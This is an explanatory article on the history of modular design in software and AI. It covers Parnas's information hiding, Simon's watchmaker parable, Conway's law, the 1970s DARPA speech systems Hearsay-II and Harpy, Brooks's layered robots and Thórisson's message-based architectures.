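# Whether AI systems can be built from independently developed modules

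## What a module and a clean interface are

Engineers build most large products in parts. One group designs an aircraft's engines and another designs its wings. Early on, they agree on how the two will join, including where the bolts go and how much weight the mounting must carry. Each group can then work for months without asking what the other is doing. In the best case, an airline can later fit a better engine to the same mounting without replacing the wing.

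It is less clear whether people can build artificial intelligence this way. A general AI system, meaning one that handles many kinds of task, might in principle consist of separate parts for vision, language and memory, each from a different laboratory. Researchers have tried versions of this since the 1970s. Yet the most capable systems of 2026 are built around a large neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, which its makers trained largely as a whole. Most of the ideas needed to ask why date from the 1960s and early 1970s, when programs first grew too large for one person to hold in mind.

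### The replacement test

A module is a part of a system that people can build, test and replace while knowing little about how the other parts work inside. Its interface is everything that the makers of the other parts may assume about it. This covers both the form and the meaning of what passes between the parts. Two teams can agree that a temperature is a number with one decimal place and still produce a broken thermostat if one team means Celsius and the other Fahrenheit.

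An interface is clean when it is complete enough that a team can replace either side without changing the other. Coupling is the degree to which changing one part makes it necessary or useful to change another. The second change is useful but not necessary when the other part would still run without it, but less well than it could. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) pointed out that a programmer can understand one module without reading the rest if only a few simple connections tie it to them.

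One way to test whether a module has a clean interface is to replace it with a different module that satisfies the same interface and see whether anything else has to change. In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, the software engineer David Parnas (2002) describes running this test with a class of students. He divided a programming project into five modules and the class into five groups, and had every member of a group write the same module by a different method. With four versions of each module, there were 1,024 possible programs. He picked 25 at random and reports that all 25 "eventually" ran. The students did not know which combinations he would pick, so they could rely only on the written interface.

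Parnas began thinking about this after a lunch in the Netherlands in 1969, during a year he spent at a Philips computer company. A colleague named Jan was writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and needed to know what happened when a program opened a file. Johan, the database expert, drew the layout of the relevant block of memory on a napkin, which Jan's team filed in a binder. Months later Johan changed the layout and forgot about the napkin, so the two products did not work when the company joined them. From then on, every change to the layout meant changing both the compiler and the database. Parnas had objected at lunch but could not say what the two should have done instead, since Jan did need some information from Johan.

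### Two ways to divide one program

David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, explained what a module is with a deliberately small example, a program that makes an index. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The title "The Old Road" produces "The Old Road", "Old Road The" and "Road The Old", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

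Most programmers would divide this job by processing step. One module reads the lines into memory, one works out the rotations, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth calls the other four in order. Each step stores its results in tables in memory, where the next step reads them.

The alternative division has six modules. One stores the lines, and the other modules access the text only by calling its functions, which can return, say, the third character of the second word of line 40. Whoever writes the storage module decides how the text is held in memory. The rotation module similarly returns characters of rotated lines on request, whether or not it actually stores any rotated lines. The other four modules handle input, sorting, output and overall control.

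Parnas then listed five decisions that someone would probably want to change and traced which modules each change would reach.

| Likely change | Divided by processing step | Divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Whether all lines stay in main memory | All five modules | Line storage |
| How tightly characters are packed | All five modules | Line storage |
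| Whether to index the rotations or store them in full | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Whether to sort everything at once or as needed | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The division by step does badly because neighbouring steps share data, and the layout of shared data is just the sort of thing people revise. His rule, which became known as information hiding, is to begin with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and to give each module one of them to hide. An interface should then contain only what will last. Dividing by step also delays the start of work, since all the groups must first design the shared tables together; under the other scheme they need to agree on little more than the names of some functions and what goes in and out of them. (The roboticist Rodney Brooks later objected to a similar division by step in robots that sense, then plan, then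 act.)

A recent experiment with AI programmers shows what happens when the division and the interface are both poor. In *The Specification Gap*, Camilo Chacón Sartori (2026) had two AI coding agents each write half of a small program without communicating, in each of 51 trials. He told one agent to store data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, which are tables looked up by key. The combined code passed 58% of its tests when both agents had full written descriptions, including the data structure to use, and 25% when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent writing the whole program passed 89% with the full descriptions and 56% with only the names and inputs.

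A fuller interface helped a lot but left a gap of 30 points. Some of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because the single agent could see the code that set up the shared data and the pair could not. Chacón Sartori also assigned the functions alternately, so the boundary cut through the shared data, which is close to the worst division under Parnas's rule. The repair he tested is more informative. An agent assigned to merge the two mismatched halves got back to 89% when it had the full description, and adding a report of the conflicts between the halves did not improve the result.

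Parnas acknowledged that information hiding can slow a program down. His second index program spends much of its time passing requests between modules, so it will run slower than the first unless the programmers take special care. He suggested a tool that would copy one module's code directly into another wherever a request occurs. This recovers the speed, but the boundaries between modules may no longer be visible in the finished program.

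Designers also have to guess what will change, which is difficult. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, uses the flight software of a US Navy aircraft as its test case. The software needed hundreds of modules, where earlier attempts had 5 to 20, and some facts could not be confined to one module. For example, the details of a replaceable hardware unit should be hidden, but the pilot's display has to show its faults. By 2002 Parnas had recognized that his own index program also failed to hide an assumption. Every module relied on the text being strings of characters, which ruled out a much faster sort that replaces words with numbers. Only one reader had ever noticed, although a good programmer could write the program in a week or two and it had been a textbook example for thirty years.

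### Simon's watchmakers

Parnas's rule helps a designer choose among divisions of a system, but it does not guarantee that any of them is good. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had addressed this problem ten years earlier in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), starting with a parable.

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start over. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies per watch, but he loses only the one he is working on when the phone rings.

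Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Hora finishes a ten-part assembly without interruption about nine times in ten (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), while Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies, but Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Simon multiplied these ratios (1/111 × 20 × 20,000) and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

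The answer is off by a factor of two. The computer scientist Jerome Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives a corrected calculation, which he credits to Tom Leighton. If *p* is the chance of a call, adding one more part takes on average *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries, and before each try the watchmaker has to have rebuilt everything up to that point. The expected number of steps to assemble *k* parts is therefore

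$$S_k = T\,(1 + S_{k-1}), \qquad \text{which works out to} \qquad S_k = \frac{T^k - 1}{p}.$$

A ten-part assembly takes about 10.6 steps on average to finish, so Hora's 111 assemblies take 1,174 steps. Tempus's single 1,000-part assembly takes 2,316,257 steps, about 1,973 times as many. Simon counted the work lost per interruption when he needed the work lost per finished assembly. His conclusion that building from stable subassemblies is much faster still holds after the correction.

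The argument assumes, though, that someone can design a watch whose subassemblies hold together on the bench. Saltzer points out that Simon's paper contains no arguments against nested designs, and supplies some. A nested design may need more components or rule out a function the product needs, and the correct grouping may be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible.

### Near-decomposability

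Simon calls a system that does allow such grouping nearly decomposable. The components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with each other. His illustration is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles within a few hours to a temperature of its own, almost regardless of the other rooms. Over several days the rooms even out too, but by then a single thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. One room affects another only through its average temperature, so that average is all the interface has to contain.

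Simon described such systems with a table of numbers showing how strongly each element affects each of the others. The same kind of table can describe a design, such as a digital camera with a light sensor and an image chip, and a photo printer with a print head and ink. The figures below are invented. Each shows how many out of ten typical changes to the part on the left force a change in the part at the top.

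*Nearly decomposable*

| | Sensor | Image chip | Print head | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor** | – | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Image chip** | 6 | – | 1 | 0 |
| **Print head** | 0 | 1 | – | 7 |
| **Ink** | 0 | 0 | 8 | – |

*Not nearly decomposable*

| | Sensor | Image chip | Print head | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor** | – | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Image chip** | 6 | – | 7 | 6 |
| **Print head** | 5 | 6 | – | 7 |
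| **Ink** | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |

In the upper table, the large numbers are in two blocks. The camera and the printer share only a standard image file, so one company can make cameras and another printers. The lower table could describe the same four parts in an instant camera whose designers tuned everything together, matching the sensor's colours to the ink and the chip's timing to the print head. The pictures might well be better, but however the designers pair up the four parts, most of the coupling is between the pairs, so nobody can safely hand half the job to another firm. Software engineers draw tables like these from real code, and *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) uses them to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser.

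Simon thought that "vanishingly few" of all imaginable systems have this block structure, yet he found it everywhere in nature. His explanation was that systems with stable parts, like Hora's watches, are the ones that have had time to form. He also noted that an economy divides fairly well into industries, except for household consumption, which has strong links to nearly all of them. Anyone proposing to divide up a mind has to ask whether some part of it, perhaps general knowledge, is linked as strongly to the rest.

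### What this means for teams

When the parts of a system depend on each other, the people building them have to talk to each other. If everyone on a project of *n* people may need to consult everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Fred Brooks calculated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that three workers need three times as much of this coordination as two, and four need six times as much. His best-known conclusion was that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A project of a hundred people has 4,950 pairs. Dividing them into ten teams of ten, with one channel between each pair of teams, reduces the number to 495, but only if the product divides the same way. Otherwise people on different teams still need to talk, and the team structure makes that harder.

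*How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), by the programmer Melvin Conway, argues that a system's design copies the communication structure of the organisation that made it. Conway reasoned that two parts of a system can connect only if the groups that designed them agreed on how. A manager who chooses how to organise the designers therefore rules out some designs before work begins. Conway's examples are more amusing than conclusive. In one, a research firm assigned five people to one compiler and three to another, and the compilers ran in five and three phases respectively.

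*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) later provided better evidence by reviewing 142 studies that bear on Conway's idea. Of the studies that described industries and firms, 70% supported it strongly, 22% partly and 8% not at all. Of those that described open collaborative projects, which were mostly in software, 56% did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let strangers coordinate through the work itself, without a shared office or employer. So Conway's law seems to be a strong tendency in firms that people can overcome.

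Some of these limits hold for machines as well. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave sets of twenty programming tasks to teams of one to five AI agents. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a job can proceed in parallel, then *s* workers can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}.$$

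When half the job has to happen in sequence, adding workers cannot more than double the speed. The teams followed this pattern, gaining most when eighteen of the twenty tasks were independent and almost nothing when sixteen depended on one another. Two of the three models tested fell short of the formula's limit even on the easy sets. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that how AI agents delegate work to one another may shape software much as Conway said human conversation does.

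### Three separate questions

People who ask whether AI is modular may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the finished system has parts. The second is whether its makers can train the parts separately, where training means automatically adjusting a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples. The third is whether different people can develop the parts without constantly consulting each other.

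A program that writes captions for photographs might use one network to turn each photograph into 500 numbers and another to turn those numbers into a sentence. If its makers train the two networks together and reward only good captions, the meaning of the numbers emerges during training without anyone deciding it. If they later retrain the photograph network from scratch, it will probably use the numbers differently, and the caption network will produce nonsense. The program has two parts, but its makers could not have trained either one without the other.

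Now suppose the laboratory freezes the photograph network and publishes it. A second laboratory can then train a new caption network to fit it. The two networks can be trained separately, as long as the photograph network comes first, but only the second laboratory can develop its network independently. It can revise the caption network whenever it likes, while the first laboratory cannot improve the photograph network without breaking the networks that others have trained to fit it. A clean interface would free both laboratories by fixing what the 500 numbers mean, so that either could build a new network to match.

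People can also develop a system in separate parts even if those parts can't be distinguished when it runs. Parnas remarked that his two index programs might be identical once assembled, although one had been far easier to divide among programmers.

Separate training also requires a way to tell whether one part is right before the others are. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need some fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Similarly, a team training one part of an AI system separately needs a score for that part that reliably tracks how well the whole system will work.

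Three positions on whether general AI systems can be divided into modules are worth testing against the history. The first is that a good division exists but nobody has found it yet. The second is that researchers already know roughly where to divide such a system, but doing so reduces performance too much for now. The third is that the parts of general intelligence depend on each other too heavily for any clean division to exist.

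## 1971 to 1991: speech systems, robots and the first doubts

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. The task seemed well suited to a system made of separate modules, because understanding speech requires several kinds of expertise. Phoneticians know how sounds vary from speaker to speaker, linguists know grammar, and neither group needs to know much about the other's work.

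The programme also had numerical targets, which a study committee set at the start. A system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a very restricted grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and take only a few times as long as the speaker, on a computer running 100 million instructions per second. The committee gave this a "moderate chance of success" by 1976.

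Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University entered two systems. They built Hearsay-II as a collection of independent modules but merged nearly all of Harpy into one large network. Both systems had to answer questions about a library of computer science abstracts, such as "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?"

### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe thirteen programs, which they call knowledge sources. These all read from and write to a shared store, the blackboard, and none calls another. The blackboard holds hypotheses about what the speaker said, each with a label (such as the word "flying"), a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard has levels, from short segments of sound through syllables and words to whole phrases.

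Each knowledge source has a condition, which specifies what must be on the blackboard before the source can contribute, and an action, which adds or changes hypotheses. For example, the source that proposes words can run once syllables appear, whichever program put them there. Usually many actions are waiting at once, so a scheduler estimates which would help most and runs that one first.

Erman and colleagues follow one sentence, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through 39 steps. One source cuts the 2.25 seconds of sound into segments and compares each with 98 speech sounds. Another groups the segments into rough types of syllable. A third looks up every word containing such a syllable, which typically gives about 50 candidates at each position. This method finds only about 75% of the words people say, and it proposes about 20 wrong words alongside each correct one.

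Other sources then look for short sequences of words that fit the grammar and extend the most credible ones in both directions. Once the system had "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", it predicted ten words that might precede it and checked them against the sound. "Any" scored 65 and "these" scored 25. The blackboard already held a separate phrase, "are any", so at step 25 the system joined the two into a complete sentence rated 85. It worked on alternatives for another twelve steps, including "are Reddy cited by", rated 80, before it accepted the correct sentence and turned it into a database query.

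Someone writing a knowledge source has to know the levels of the blackboard and the form of a hypothesis, but not which other sources exist. The group wrote about 40 sources in three years, with one or two people working on each. Their first complete set ran in January 1976 and got more than 90% of sentences wrong, even with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September they had a substantially different set that came close to the programme's targets. Erman and colleagues credit the common framework for this quick improvement. They also believe that using it took less work than building each version separately would have, though nobody tried building them that way.

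The ratings were still a weak point in the interface. Any source could read them, but an 80 from one source did not necessarily mean the same as an 80 from another. The Hearsay-II group combined ratings by rules of thumb. The firm Bolt Beranek and Newman handled this better in HWIM, its entry in the programme. It measured how reliable each component's ratings were on test data and used the results to convert them all to a common scale of probability, which made components easier to add or change. HWIM was otherwise less modular than Hearsay-II, because its components called each other directly.

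Poor ratings also forced the Hearsay-II group to give up some of the system's flexibility. They had wanted the scheduler to choose freely among actions at every level, but the ratings of sounds and syllables were too inaccurate to guide it. So they ran the lowest levels as a fixed pipeline, in which each program takes the previous one's output as its input.

### Harpy's single network

Bruce Lowerre based Harpy on a comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, which he described in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. Hearsay-I had separate modules and an early form of blackboard. Dragon, by James Baker, put its knowledge of sounds, words and grammar into one network and searched every path through it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks and Hearsay-I 69%, but that Dragon was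 five to ten times slower. Lowerre kept the single network and looked for a faster way to search it.

To see how the network is built, suppose the grammar allows "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". A program first draws these six sentences as paths through a network of words, so that "please" leads to both "help" and "show". It then replaces each word with a smaller network of its pronunciations and adjusts the sounds where words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didja". The network for the full task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compute.

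To recognise a sentence, Harpy works through the sound from left to right and keeps a list of the paths that have matched best so far. At each segment it extends these paths and drops any that score too far below the best one. This method, called beam search, keeps many paths when the sound is ambiguous and few when one path is clearly best. It typically checks only about 3% of the network. A path with one or two badly matching sounds can stay on the list long enough for later words to confirm it.

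People wrote Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and word-boundary rules separately, and someone could correct the pronunciation of "please" without reading the grammar. The compiling program then merged all three into one network, so the only separate part when Harpy ran was the first stage, which cuts up the sound. Because of the merging, people could add only the kinds of knowledge they could express as a piece of network, which took increasing ingenuity. Parnas had already noticed with his two index programs that a system could have more parts when written than when run.

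### Why Harpy did better

The official results date from September 1976. A sentence counted as understood if the system produced the right database query, even if it misrecognized a word.

| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers in the test | Many | 5 | 1 |
| Sentences in the test | – | 184 | 22 |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% | 9% (26% with a harder grammar) |
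| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 28 million | 85 million |

Harpy was the only system in the programme that clearly met the targets. HWIM misunderstood 56% of its sentences, although its task was different and its grammar much less restrictive. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences, so it is not very precise. Reddy gives an error rate of 16% with the same grammar on about 100 sentences that the group had used during development.

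One laboratory built both systems and tested them on the same task, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as the period offers. Yet Erman and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's accuracy, and only one is clearly about modules. Searching Harpy's merged network took so little computation that the system could keep following doubtful paths, while Hearsay-II had to discard hypotheses earlier and sometimes discarded the right one. Dividing the system made it less efficient, as it did in Parnas's second index program.

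Harpy also had better rules for how sounds change between words, but only because of how the two projects had developed. Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Finally, Harpy's developers had tested and adjusted it far more. Their test runs took less computing and they had settled the design earlier, while the Hearsay-II group replaced most of its design in the programme's last year. Reddy thought that even the older Hearsay-I design would have met the targets if its developers had known as much about speech sounds in 1972 as they did by the end of the programme.

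The result suggests that independent modules are most useful while nobody knows what the system should look like, not that they make a bad speech system. Erman and colleagues similarly say that once researchers have found a satisfactory method, they can compile it into something faster and may no longer need the flexibility of a blackboard. This is the opposite of the idea that a field's systems become modular as the field matures. Erman and colleagues did expect the blackboard to regain its advantage on harder tasks, with more kinds of knowledge than a network could hold. Researchers soon applied it to images, protein structure and planning, but speech researchers followed Dragon and Harpy, and decades later went further by training all the parts of a system together.

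### Marr's principle of modular design

Blackboards were a convenient way for programmers to organise their work, but the neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), gave a reason to think that intelligence itself is modular. According to his principle of modular design, any large computation should consist of small parts that are as nearly independent as the task allows. Otherwise, improving one part requires compensating changes in many others at the same time. Such a system would be very hard to improve, whether by a programmer or by evolution, which proceeds by small changes without foresight. Evolved brains should therefore be modular. The argument is close to Simon's explanation of why nearly decomposable systems are common in nature.

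Marr's best evidence came from pairs of random-dot images made by the psychologist Béla Julesz. The second image is a copy of the first, except that a square in the middle has moved slightly to one side and fresh dots fill the gap. Each image looks like noise on its own, but a viewer who sees one with each eye sees a square floating in space. Neither image contains a recognisable square, so the brain must be able to work out depth solely from the differences between them. Marr concluded that researchers could study this ability separately from others, such as the perception of motion. He proposed that several such processes add their results to a common map of the distance and slope of visible surfaces.

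The dots show that people can perceive depth without other information, but not that they ignore other information when they have it. Depth perception is also close to the senses, where it is fairly clear what the answer should be. Marr accepted that some problems might have no simple theory because they are solved by many processes acting at once. His example was protein folding. It remained unclear whether reasoning and common sense were more like depth perception or more like protein folding.

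### Brooks's argument against dividing by function

Robot builders had mostly assumed a three-part design. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) describes a sensing system that turns sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, a planning system that uses the model to work out a plan, and a third system that carries out the plan. These robots were slow, and the world could change while they were planning. If one step went wrong, the robot might continue with the rest of the plan. Somebody then had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop, which Gat calls "running researcher syndrome".

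Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that the division into sensing and planning systems was wrong, so improving those systems would not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) starts from the claim that nobody yet knows the right pieces to divide intelligence into. AI had split into subjects such as vision, planning, learning and knowledge representation, but these are names for groups of researchers, and human intelligence might not divide along the same lines.

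Brooks also argued that even if researchers had the right list of pieces, they would not know the right interfaces. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a classic puzzle in which a monkey has to climb on a box to reach bananas. Programs that solve it receive a description of the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. What a vision module should output therefore depends on the system's task, and a general system might be given almost any task.

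Researchers avoided this difficulty by choosing their own inputs and outputs. Planning researchers could assume that vision systems would one day supply a tidy list of objects, and vision researchers could assume that a drawing of the edges in a picture was a useful result. Hardly anyone connected the two kinds of system, so neither group found out whether its assumption was realistic.

Brooks argued that this design makes it very hard to connect the modules and see what happens. A planner alone cannot move a robot, so researchers need a whole chain of modules from sensor to motor before they have any behaviour to test. Yet they cannot tell which modules and interfaces the chain needs until they have tested realistic versions.

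Brooks illustrated this with a story about researchers in the 1890s who hope to build a flying machine. A time machine takes them to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. Back in the 1890s, they start copying what they saw and make good progress on the seats and double-paned windows. The project is too large for one group, so they split into specialists who seldom talk to each other. The seat designers use solid steel. Someone suggests hollow tubes to save weight, but the others answer that weight cannot be a problem, because such an enormous machine obviously flew. The researchers also abandon aerodynamics, because none of the passengers they questioned knew anything about it.

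The seats might pass every test a seat designer would think of, but they fail because all the parts of an aircraft share a weight limit. Someone who has only seen the cabin has no reason to write that limit into the interface.

Brooks's claim about the right pieces concerns what people knew "at the moment", so someone could still find a good division later. The problem of testing is more serious, and the speech programme provides evidence on both sides. Reddy counted 10 to 15 major design decisions in a speech system, each with several workable options, and put the number of possible designs between a million and a hundred million. He thought the choices affected each other too much for anyone to judge one outside a complete system, which supports Brooks.

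But the speech researchers also found ways to test parts before the whole system was finished. Reddy's group built a series of complete systems that they intended to throw away. At Bolt Beranek and Newman, people did the work of components that did not exist yet, and programs gradually replaced them. A module can be tested this way as long as something does the job of the modules it interacts with.

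A simulated module has to be realistic, however. The Stanford Research Institute, which used a simulated word recogniser, found that starting from the most credible word anywhere in a sentence worked less well than some left-to-right searches. The Hearsay-II group found that starting in the middle was clearly better. Erman and colleagues think the results differed because Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words, which were much more reliable than single words. The best way to search depended on how often the input was wrong, and two teams could easily agree on the input's format without agreeing on its error rate.

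### Dividing by activity

Brooks proposed to divide a robot into layers according to what each one does, such as avoiding obstacles or exploring. Each layer would have its own connection from sensors to motors and only as much perception as it needs. A robot with one layer can already do something, so its designers can test it in a real room before they add the next. Brooks thought this order of work also matched evolution, which took some three billion years to get from single cells to insects and comparatively little time after that to produce people who could write.

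His first robot, Allen, shows how two layers combine. The lower layer keeps the robot from hitting things. It treats each sonar echo as a push away from an object. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so a wall one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The layer adds up the pushes and, if the total is large enough, drives the robot in that direction. A separate reflex stops the robot when something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.

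The upper layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random direction, combines it with the pushes from the obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the lower layer's command. Brooks calls replacing one signal with another "suppression". The stopping reflex still works. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks's original account of the method, stresses that lower layers keep functioning as designers add higher ones.

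This avoids several of the problems he had identified. The designer of a lower layer does not need to know about the layers above it, and using real sensors and motors makes it hard to rely on convenient assumptions. The method could also work with very little hardware. Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, whose whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer made a car chase moving objects and another kept it from hitting anything. Together they made the car follow an object at a short distance, although neither layer contained any information about the other.

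### How far the layers went

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991). He agrees that people can do a surprising amount without reasoning. Someone assembling a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, mostly needs to know where to look. But he objects to the further claim, which he attributes to Brooks, that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts.

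For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise what different things have in common and to combine that with other ideas. A person with the concept of red can apply it to apples and paint, and imagine a red version of something that is not red. Kirsh argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much simpler with them. He also rejects the claim that concepts are too slow for everyday action, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds.

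Kirsh's argument has a consequence for how engineers divide their work, though that was not his subject. He points out that some information inside a vision system, such as a faint edge, is meaningful only to the next stage of vision. A concept, by contrast, is useful because it can be stored in memory and used in many different activities. A robot with concepts would therefore need something that all its activity layers share, and every layer would depend on the form of what was shared, as the steps did in Parnas's first index program. Dividing a robot by activity works best when the activities need to exchange little information.

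Oren Etzioni, who was building software agents at the University of Washington, questioned the need for robots. In *Intelligence without Robots* he argues that an agent working in a real operating system or database also has to cope with a real environment, at much lower cost. His group's Unix agent had to plan with incomplete information and act before its plan was complete. This answers the worry about uncorrected assumptions well, because the researchers did not design Unix to suit their planner. It helps less with the question of interfaces, because an operating system already supplies information as symbols, which removes the step from seeing to reasoning that Brooks thought nobody understood.

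The most direct evidence against Brooks's layers came from engineers who tried to use them. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported in 1991 that the method's main fault was being "not sufficiently modular". As Gat quotes them, upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so designers could not work on the layers independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

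Allen's design shows how this can happen. The wandering layer uses the pushes that the lower layer computes and replaces a particular signal inside the lower layer. If someone improved the lower layer by replacing the pushes with a map of free space, the wandering layer would stop working. The designer can ignore the wandering layer when first building the lower layer, but not when changing it later. The same is true of the published photograph network in the captioning example.

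Brooks had suggested that layers could avoid such connections by communicating through the world. The third layer of the robot Allen, which steered towards distant places, measured how far the robot had actually moved and corrected for what the lower layers had done. Hartley and Pipitone seldom found communication through the world useful, because similar situations could call for different actions depending on what the robot was doing. They also found cases where the lower layer should overrule the higher one. By 1990 Brooks's group had a new programming language that grouped small processes into behaviours and prevented one behaviour from accessing the processes inside another, which suggests that the group had noticed a similar problem.

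The most ambitious of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. According to Gat, there is no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake, and no later robot of the same kind matched it. Gat is not a neutral judge, having helped develop a competing approach in which upper layers send advice or settings to lower ones without overriding their results. Two robots that used this approach, Tooth and Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat acknowledges their task was easier than Herbert's.

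Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently developed similar designs with three parts. A controller runs simple behaviours such as following a wall, a sequencer chooses which behaviour to run next, and a planner does slow calculations in the background. Gat thinks the groups converged because each part handles time differently: the controller stores almost nothing about the past, the sequencer keeps track of it, and the planner makes predictions. The controller can sometimes fail, but it must detect its own failures so that the other parts can respond. The design brought back planning, but the robot no longer had to wait for a finished plan before moving. One of the groups, under Peter Bonasso, later replaced its sequencer with a system that James Firby had developed elsewhere. These robots did only a few physical tasks, but for those tasks the parts were separate enough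 that one laboratory could use another's.

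## 1995 to 2011: general AI systems assembled by hand

Holding a conversation takes more abilities at once than following a wall or fetching a can. A machine has to listen, watch, remember, choose a reply, and move its face and hands in time with its voice. In the mid-1990s Kristinn Thórisson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an on-screen character called Gandalf that did this while guiding people around the solar system. A few years later, more than 20 people at five institutions built Grace, a robot for a contest in which robots had to find the registration desk at a conference, sign up and give a talk about themselves.

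Thórisson thought such projects wasted effort because each group wrote so much from scratch. He spent about a decade developing a method for assembling broad AI systems from separate modules, then argued that no such method could produce general intelligence.

### Messages as interfaces

In *Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences*, Thórisson, Benko and colleagues (2004) modeled their method on LEGO bricks. The method rests on the conjecture, which they acknowledged was disputed, that a suitable combination of interacting modules can reproduce a mind.

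The modules communicate through a blackboard, as in Hearsay-II, but each module subscribes to particular types of message. When any module posts a message, the board sends a copy to every module subscribed to that type. A module that posts "the user is looking at the agent" needs no information about which modules, if any, will read it. All of a module's input and output should appear in these messages, so the list of message types serves as the interface.

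A team using the method first writes a few scenes showing what the system should do. It divides the work into five to ten modules, looks for existing software to use for some of them, and specifies the messages the modules will exchange. It then works through the scenes on a whiteboard to check whether each module gets the right information in time. Before anyone writes the full modules, the team connects dummy versions that print the messages they receive and post prepared replies. The dummy versions serve the same purpose as the people who stood in for missing components in the speech programme.

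As a test, five students, none of them specialising in AI, built Mirage, a ghostly figure that appeared to stand in a real room when viewed through special glasses. The user could point at an object and ask what it was, or ask for the day's news. Mirage had eight modules, and the students finished it in nine weeks, doing about two months of full-time work in total. To their surprise, every module except speech recognition worked as planned.

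The team had more trouble deciding where one module ended and another began. They could not agree whether perception belonged inside the program that simulated the room. They eventually split perception in two, because the graphics software could already calculate what the user was pointing at. They also put the speech synthesiser into the simulated room so that Mirage's voice would match its movements, although they thought its "mind" should choose the intonation. Even a clear list of messages could confuse a newcomer. The published example defines "Hear:On" as "Speech stopped" and "Hear:Off" as "Speech started".

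### The radio host and ASIMO

A larger project was an artificial radio host that would interview callers by telephone. In *Methods for Complex Single-Mind Architecture Designs*, Thórisson, Jonsdottir and Nivel describe three versions of the part that decides when to speak. That part alone had about 20 modules.

The first version kept track of states such as "I have the turn" and "the other person is giving me the turn", and used a set of rules to move between them. It waited for a pause of at least a second before speaking, while people typically wait 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Adding a state to a system like this usually means revising many of the old rules. The group avoided that by moving each rule into its own module, which posted a message when it was time to change state. The second version then needed only one new state, one new module and a changed setting in an existing module, and it reduced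 the wait to 0.4 seconds. The third version left the earlier parts unchanged and let a planning module force a change of state from outside, so the host could interrupt.

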